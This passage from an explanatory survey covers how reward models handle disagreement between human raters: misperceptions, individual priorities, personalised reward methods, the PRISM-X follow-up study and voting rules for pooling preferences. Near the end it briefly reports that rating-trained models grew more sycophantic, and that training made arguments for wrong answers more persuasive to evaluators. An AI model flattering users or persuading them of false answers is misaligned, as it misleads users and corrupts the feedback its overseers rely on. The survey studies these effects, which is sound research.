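| Chan and colleagues | Diagnosing pneumonia | Skill and preferences | Equal skill would cut variation in diagnosis rates by 39%, equal preferences by 29% | Depends on a model of how radiologists decide |
| Higashi | Judging faces, art, photographs and jokes | Differences in emphasis and reversed tastes | Emphasis was enough for most datasets | No similarity and liking judgments from the same people |
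| Ghafouri and colleagues | Rating similar prompts | Consistent and inconsistent ratings | 19.9% of pairs inconsistent in PRISM, 35.7% in PluriHarms | Many pairs were not true repeats |

The numbers measure different things, so they cannot be averaged. For example, an agreement rate of 92.8% on attributes does not mean that perception causes 7.2% of disagreement, because a single missed error can decide a comparison.

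The shares would also vary by task, even with the same raters. When one answer contains a subtle error, raters may disagree mostly because some of them miss it, whereas taste may explain most of the disagreement when both answers are correct and differ only in length.

For a particular task, a developer could estimate the shares by having the same raters judge the same answers twice and rate the important attributes separately. But the shares would not stay fixed, because each rater's total depends on what they perceive multiplied by the weight they give it. Suppose two raters give accuracy weights of 3 and 1. If neither notices the wrong dose, it causes no disagreement, but if both notice it, their totals differ by 2 points solely because of their priorities. Training raters to spot errors may therefore increase the share due to priorities, even though nobody's priorities have changed.

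## What a reward model should correct, pool or preserve

A developer can treat the causes of disagreement differently without knowing exactly how much each contributes. In the wrong-dose example, the developer only needs to know that one rater would change her choice if she saw a dosage table and another would not.

### A treatment for each cause

Occasion noise is the easiest cause to treat, because averaging reduces it without overriding anyone's wishes. A developer needs some repeated judgments to measure the noise, but can spend the rest of the budget on new comparisons. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to predict what share of raters would prefer each answer. They used either ten labels for each of 5,000 comparisons or one label for each of 50,000. The single labels led to better predictions, with a mean squared error of 0.076 rather than 0.097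 for one of the two models. But the training methods also differed, and the labels came from an AI model playing random personas.

Misperceptions that can be checked need correction, since most raters may share them and pooling their ratings would not remove the error. Ideally, the rater makes the correction herself. If she missed a dosage error, for example, the developer can show her the dosage table, ask her to choose again and train on the second choice. If that costs too much, the developer can check accuracy against a reference source and ask raters only about qualities that no source can settle.

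Changing labels without consulting raters is riskier. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) often preferred answers that complied with harmful requests over refusals. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these votes before training a reward model, its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities did not suffer. But many of these voters could presumably see that an answer was sexual or illegal and chose it anyway, so reversing their votes overrides a priority. A developer may have good reasons to do this, but should record it as a policy decision, not the correction of a mistake.

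Thresholds need calibration. *PEBS* estimates how each PRISM participant uses the 100-point scale. Converting rewards to ratings separately for each person, instead of using one conversion for everybody, reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3. The share of pairs in the right order stayed at 68.3%, because shifting and stretching one person's scores doesn't reorder them. Calibration therefore helps developers who train on ratings or set a cut-off, but does little for those who train on comparisons. For a label such as "harmful", raters could estimate the chance of harm and the developer could apply one published cut-off. This would replace the raters' views on how much risk is acceptable with the developer's, so it is partly a policy decision.

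When raters read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it and collect new labels, because no formula can recover a rater's answer to a question she never considered.

A reward model should preserve raters' priorities. A chatbot that adapts to each user can follow that user's priorities. If everyone receives the same answer, the developer has to combine different people's priorities and should state the rule for doing so.

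### A two-stage reward model

A reward model with two stages can apply these treatments together. A shared attribute model, φ (phi), scores each answer on qualities such as accuracy, brevity and warmth. Each rater's priorities then turn the attribute scores into a choice:

P(A over B) = σ(s_j · w_j · [φ(A) − φ(B)]).

The list w_j holds rater j's weights, and s_j is a positive number that describes how reliably her choices follow them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar model without s_j and learns φ entirely from raters' choices between answers. To correct misperceptions, a reward model should instead learn the checkable attributes in φ from verified facts, such as official dose limits or the results of running a program. It can learn a quality like warmth from raters' judgments of which answer is warmer.

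Separate attribute labels are necessary because choices alone don't show which part of φ represents accuracy. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a closely related model. Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1. The model predicts the same choices if the two attributes are instead "accuracy plus brevity", with a weight of 3, and "brevity", with a weight of −2. The negative weight would wrongly suggest that the rater dislikes short answers.

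In the wrong-dose example, φ(A) − φ(B) is −1 for accuracy and +1 for brevity for every rater. With s_j = 1, the model correctly predicts the choices of the two raters who saw the error. But it gives the rater who missed it a 12% chance of choosing A instead of 73%, because she has the same weights as the B voter.

One surprising choice would have little effect on her estimated weight on accuracy. If she often misses errors, however, training will lower that weight to fit her choices, and the model will represent her missed errors as a weaker preference for accuracy. Lowering s_j would not fix this, because it would also make her choices about brevity look unreliable.

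The developer can solve this by fitting her weights to what she perceived and then applying them to the facts. During training, the developer replaces φ(A) − φ(B) with her attribute judgments, d_j. She perceived no difference in accuracy and greater brevity in A, so her choice is consistent with weights of 3 on accuracy and 1 on brevity. The model then uses φ to score answers for her, which puts B ahead by 2. If she gave no attribute judgments, the developer can use her results on planted errors to estimate how much of a difference in accuracy she usually perceives.

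### Fitting the weights

Few raters make enough choices for a developer to estimate their weights separately. The model therefore assumes that personal weights vary around a population average:

w_j = w̄ + δ_j,

where w̄ is the average and δ_j is rater j's departure from it. With φ fixed, training looks for the values of w̄, δ_j and s_j that make the recorded choices most probable. A penalty on the squared size of δ_j discourages large departures that rest on little evidence.

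This pull towards the average is called *shrinkage*. For a single weight, the result is roughly

ω × (the rater's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the population average), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true weights across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate. Suppose the average weight on brevity is 1, τ² is 0.25, and one rater's own estimate is 2. After 13 comparisons that differ only in brevity, V is about 0.75, so ω is 0.25 and the shrunken estimate is 1.25. After 130 comparisons, V is about 0.075 and the shrunken estimate rises to 1.77. *PEBS* uses the same formula for rating scales, where shrinkage reduced the error of the personal conversions from 23.7 points to 23.3.

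The model also needs a constraint on s_j and the size of w_j. A rater with weights of 3 and 1 and an s_j of 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with weights of 6 and 2 and an s_j of 0.5. The data therefore can't distinguish a careful rater with moderate preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Repeating comparisons doesn't help, because the two raters would contradict themselves equally often.

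One solution is to make the absolute values of each rater's weights add up to the same total. The weights then describe only proportions, while s_j describes how consistently the rater applies them. If a developer averages the weights, this constraint gives every rater an equal say, however strongly they feel. The model should also keep s_j positive. Otherwise it could treat a rater with unusual tastes as an adversary, as the reliability-weighted Bradley–Terry model can.

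Fitting weights takes relatively little data once the attribute judgments are fixed. Cao and colleagues compared reweighting AI judges' attribute judgments with retraining the judges. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting did better for all four judges. The smallest judge reached 67.8% with reweighting and 65.7% with retraining. With all the training labels, retraining did better for three of the four, perhaps because it could also change the judges' perceptions. The weights described datasets rather than individual people, and most people would never supply 256 labels.

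### When the attribute model is wrong

Errors in φ affect everyone. If φ scores the two doses as equally accurate, the model will favour A for anyone who likes brevity, including a rater who would reject the dangerous dose. Her vote for B, which reflects what she knows about the dose, will also look like a dislike of short answers, because brevity is the only difference that φ records.

AI models are a poor source for the accuracy part of φ, since the judges studied by Cao and colleagues often disagreed about factual accuracy when they chose different winners. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers from their analysis, partly because their numerical summaries of text were unlikely to encode correctness. Developers therefore need outside checks for φ. They should also recheck the facts in an answer when raters who are good at finding planted errors keep choosing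 against the model's prediction on it.

Leaving an attribute out of φ can also make raters appear to have a preference they don't have. Movva and colleagues examined Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected in five countries. They found that emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This is probably because sustainability had little to do with the raters' prompts. If φ did not measure relevance, the reward model would represent this effect as a dislike of environmentalism.

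### Other ways to model disagreement

Many proposed reward models represent disagreement without separating perception from priorities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score, as the review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains. A divided population then produces a much wider spread of scores than an indifferent one, even if their averages match. This probably explains why models that predicted a spread were better at detecting split comparisons in *Diverging Preferences*.

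Li and colleagues trained judges to predict directly how raters split. A judge gives the probability p that a rater will prefer B and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of raters prefer B, answering 70% earns 0.79 on average, while answering 100% earns 0.70. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true share. Training reduced one model's mean squared error to 0.076, compared with 0.107 when the untrained model reasoned step by step before giving a probability.

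Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept a single score but trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between two responses' scores when people were likely to agree on the better one. They had an AI model vote ten times on each pair and increased the gap with the margin of the vote, which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight to two and 0 for an even split. On 106 test items with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and three annotators' estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For items with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

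Mixture models look for several groups of preferences. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train K reward functions together with a router that decides how much each should count for a prompt x:

P(A over B) = Σ_k f_k(x) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)),

where f_k(x) is the share given to reward function k. They prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error it cannot remove when groups choose differently. After the researchers adjusted the router with 50 examples per attribute, MiCRo predicted 78.3% of HelpSteer2 test comparisons correctly, compared with 76.3% for a single reward function. On another dataset, RPR, the figures were 82.2% and 65.9%.

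However, Shen and colleagues created the conflicting labels in these tests by treating ratings of different attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, as separate preferences. The labels did not come from people with conflicting values. The results show that a mixture can separate answers to different questions, which could help when raters interpret "helpful" differently, but they are weak evidence that a mixture can find groups with different priorities.

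Low-rank models give each person their own mix of a few shared reward functions. *LoRe* (2025) is a well-known example, but a formatting bug affected its published results. Eldagla and colleagues report that the code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which answer had been rejected. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

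Eldagla and colleagues then built a version that separates the population average from each person's deviation from it, as in the two-stage model. They tested it on 200 people from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. It predicted about 67% of new comparisons correctly, 3 percentage points more than the reward model they started from. Removing all the personal terms changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal terms also did not reliably improve predictions on PRISM or for Community Alignment raters with at least 250 comparisons.

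The method can find strong differences between people's preferences. For 60 simulated people with planted preferences, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, while one shared set of weights predicted 52%. Real preferences may be weaker, or the model's internal representation may not capture them.

Ideal-point models can also serve as reward models. In *PAL* (2024), each person's ideal is a weighted average of a few prototypes. If length were the only dimension and the prototypes were 100 and 500 words, someone with weights of 25% and 75% would have an ideal of 400 words. Because PAL learns the prototypes from everyone's data, it can adapt to a new user with a few examples, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

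*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) aims to protect groups that a pooled model would neglect. It learns a reward function for each group, then trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. Finding the groups is difficult in practice. When Shen and colleagues tested the kind of fixed mixture that MaxMin-RLHF uses, it correctly predicted 76.0% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, no better than a single reward function.

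Movva and colleagues personalise only features that a developer has inspected. Their method finds 32 recurring differences between paired answers, and an AI model describes each in words. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Personalising this feature, with 16 conversations per person, improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 1.1%. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal terms on the same dataset, so it may be easier to learn one well-chosen preference than a general profile.

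The table shows what each method could do with a rater who regularly misses wrong doses and therefore chooses short, confident answers.

| Method | What it learns about disagreement | What happens to her misperception |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional models | The spread or split of opinion | It becomes part of the spread, alongside differences in taste |
| Mixtures | Several reward functions | Raters who make the same mistake may get their own reward function |
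| Low-rank models | Personal weights on shared reward functions | It becomes a personal preference |
| Ideal-point models | A personal ideal | It moves her ideal towards short, confident answers |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A reward function for each group | Training may favour it if her group is worst off |
| Selected interpretable features | Personal weights on approved features | It survives if the developer approves a feature such as a confident tone |
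| Two-stage model | Personal weights on verified attributes | It survives unless the developer also measures what she perceived |

### PRISM participants two years later

Most tests of personalisation use predicted choices or simulated users. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues instead invited PRISM participants to try models trained on their own ratings. 530 people from 52 countries took part in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study.

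Participants' stated wishes had changed little, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When shown the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Given the chance to edit it, 46.8% did, mostly making small changes. The only wish that became significantly more common was for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%. This is encouraging evidence that priorities last, but it is easy to agree with a general statement you wrote yourself, and agreeing with it doesn't show that people would rate the same answers the same way.

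Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings;
- a version trained on the same ratings that also learned a numerical profile of each participant;
- a Llama model that received a written description of the participant, based on demographics or on past ratings and conversations.

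Participants talked to all four side by side about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. They picked their favourite of the first responses, then continued the conversations and rated each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | — |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
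| Trained with personal profiles | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Personal profiles raised ratings by only 1.46 points beyond what pooled training achieved. The difference was statistically significant for ratings, but not for which model people ranked first after the full conversations. Participants were also somewhat inconsistent within a single session, ranking their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time.

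The small gain could mean that people want similar things, or that their 2023 ratings contained too little information about them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may also adapt to individuals indirectly, because people's prompts reveal something about their preferences. The written descriptions may have done badly because they led to shorter answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first response raised the odds of choosing it by 57%.

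Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic: they agreed too readily and flattered users, and their sycophancy rose by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 10. With length and other traits held equal, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Some participants may have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it, while others may have thought that the model agreed with them because they were right. The experiment did not distinguish between these cases, and a personal profile could preserve either the preference or the misperception.

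### Users' experience, disputed facts and limited data

Correcting perception can go too far. A user who finds an answer cold or confusing is judging its effect on her, which is not an error that a reference book could correct. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that users should ideally judge the answers personalised for them. Its reward models' scores correlated only at about 0.3 with human ratings. φ should therefore vary between users for warmth and clarity, but have one shared value for factual accuracy. A correct answer also helps only if the user believes it. If someone distrusts B because it sounds hesitant, the developer should train the chatbot to state the correct dose more plainly.

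A more difficult objection is that correction gives power to whoever defines the facts. A government could present its account of a disputed event as verified, and standard medical advice sometimes turns out to be wrong. Even a simple factual question, such as the date of Malaysia's independence, can have two defensible answers. Developers can limit this power by correcting only claims with an accepted method of checking, publishing their sources and letting raters challenge them. But if developers leave every perception uncorrected, whoever writes the most convincing text gains power instead. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after training had made the arguments for those answers more persuasive.

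Personal data are also scarce. When Eldagla and colleagues adapted their model to new people with five comparisons each, it predicted their choices 1.2 percentage points worse than the population average did. A model should therefore start with the average and depart from it only when a person's choices justify the change. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) describes a method that learns common directions of preference from anonymous data, then builds a reward function for a new user from their answers to a few questions.

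Developers can also ask people what they want. On average, PRISM-X participants scored the acceptability of methods based on explicit ratings or stated wishes at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. Simulated users are a poor substitute for asking. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the models based on that person's real conversations, it identified the participant's favourite only 40.1% of the time.

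Personal terms have improved predictions only a little so far, so developers with limited money should improve φ first. Checking a dose once can improve the answer for every user, while learning one person's taste helps only that person.

### Combining different priorities

Knowing everyone's perceptions and priorities perfectly would still not determine which single answer a group should receive. Suppose five people rank answers X, Y and Z from best to worst. Three of them rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X.

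*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bradley–Terry training on individual votes ranks answers by the Borda rule, which orders them by their average vote share against the other answers. This holds exactly when the model has unlimited comparisons and can score every answer freely. For example, suppose X receives 60% of the vote against both Y and Z, an average of 60%. If Y receives 40% against X and 100% against Z, its average is 70%, so Y wins.

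Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This seemingly routine data cleaning changes the result, because training then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many of these pairwise contests each answer wins. X now wins because it beats both Y and Z.

The choice of candidates can also change the winner. If the developer leaves out Z, which nobody ranks first, X wins under either rule. If the developer adds several near-copies of Z, Y's lead under the Borda rule grows, because everyone ranks Y above every copy. Language models often produce such near-copies, so the winner can depend on which answers they happened to generate.

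Averaging and the MaxMin rule can choose different options when we know how strongly people prefer each one. Suppose the three people in the majority score X, Y and Z at 10, 4 and 0, and the two in the minority score them at 3, 5 and 4. X has the highest average, 7.2, compared with 4.4 for Y. The MaxMin rule compares the scores from whichever group is worse off under each option, so it chooses Y, with 4, over X, with 3. Both calculations assume that a score of 4 means the same for everyone, which we can't establish from people's choices alone.

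Each rule has a reasonable defence. The average gives weight to strong preferences, the MaxMin rule protects people who would otherwise do badly, and the Borda rule favours answers that are widely acceptable, though these may be bland. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on majority votes and does not settle how to represent minorities fairly. A developer can measure how often the rules choose different answers, but still has to decide which losses are acceptable and for whom, and whether some priorities, such as preferring a shorter answer over a safe dose, should count at all.
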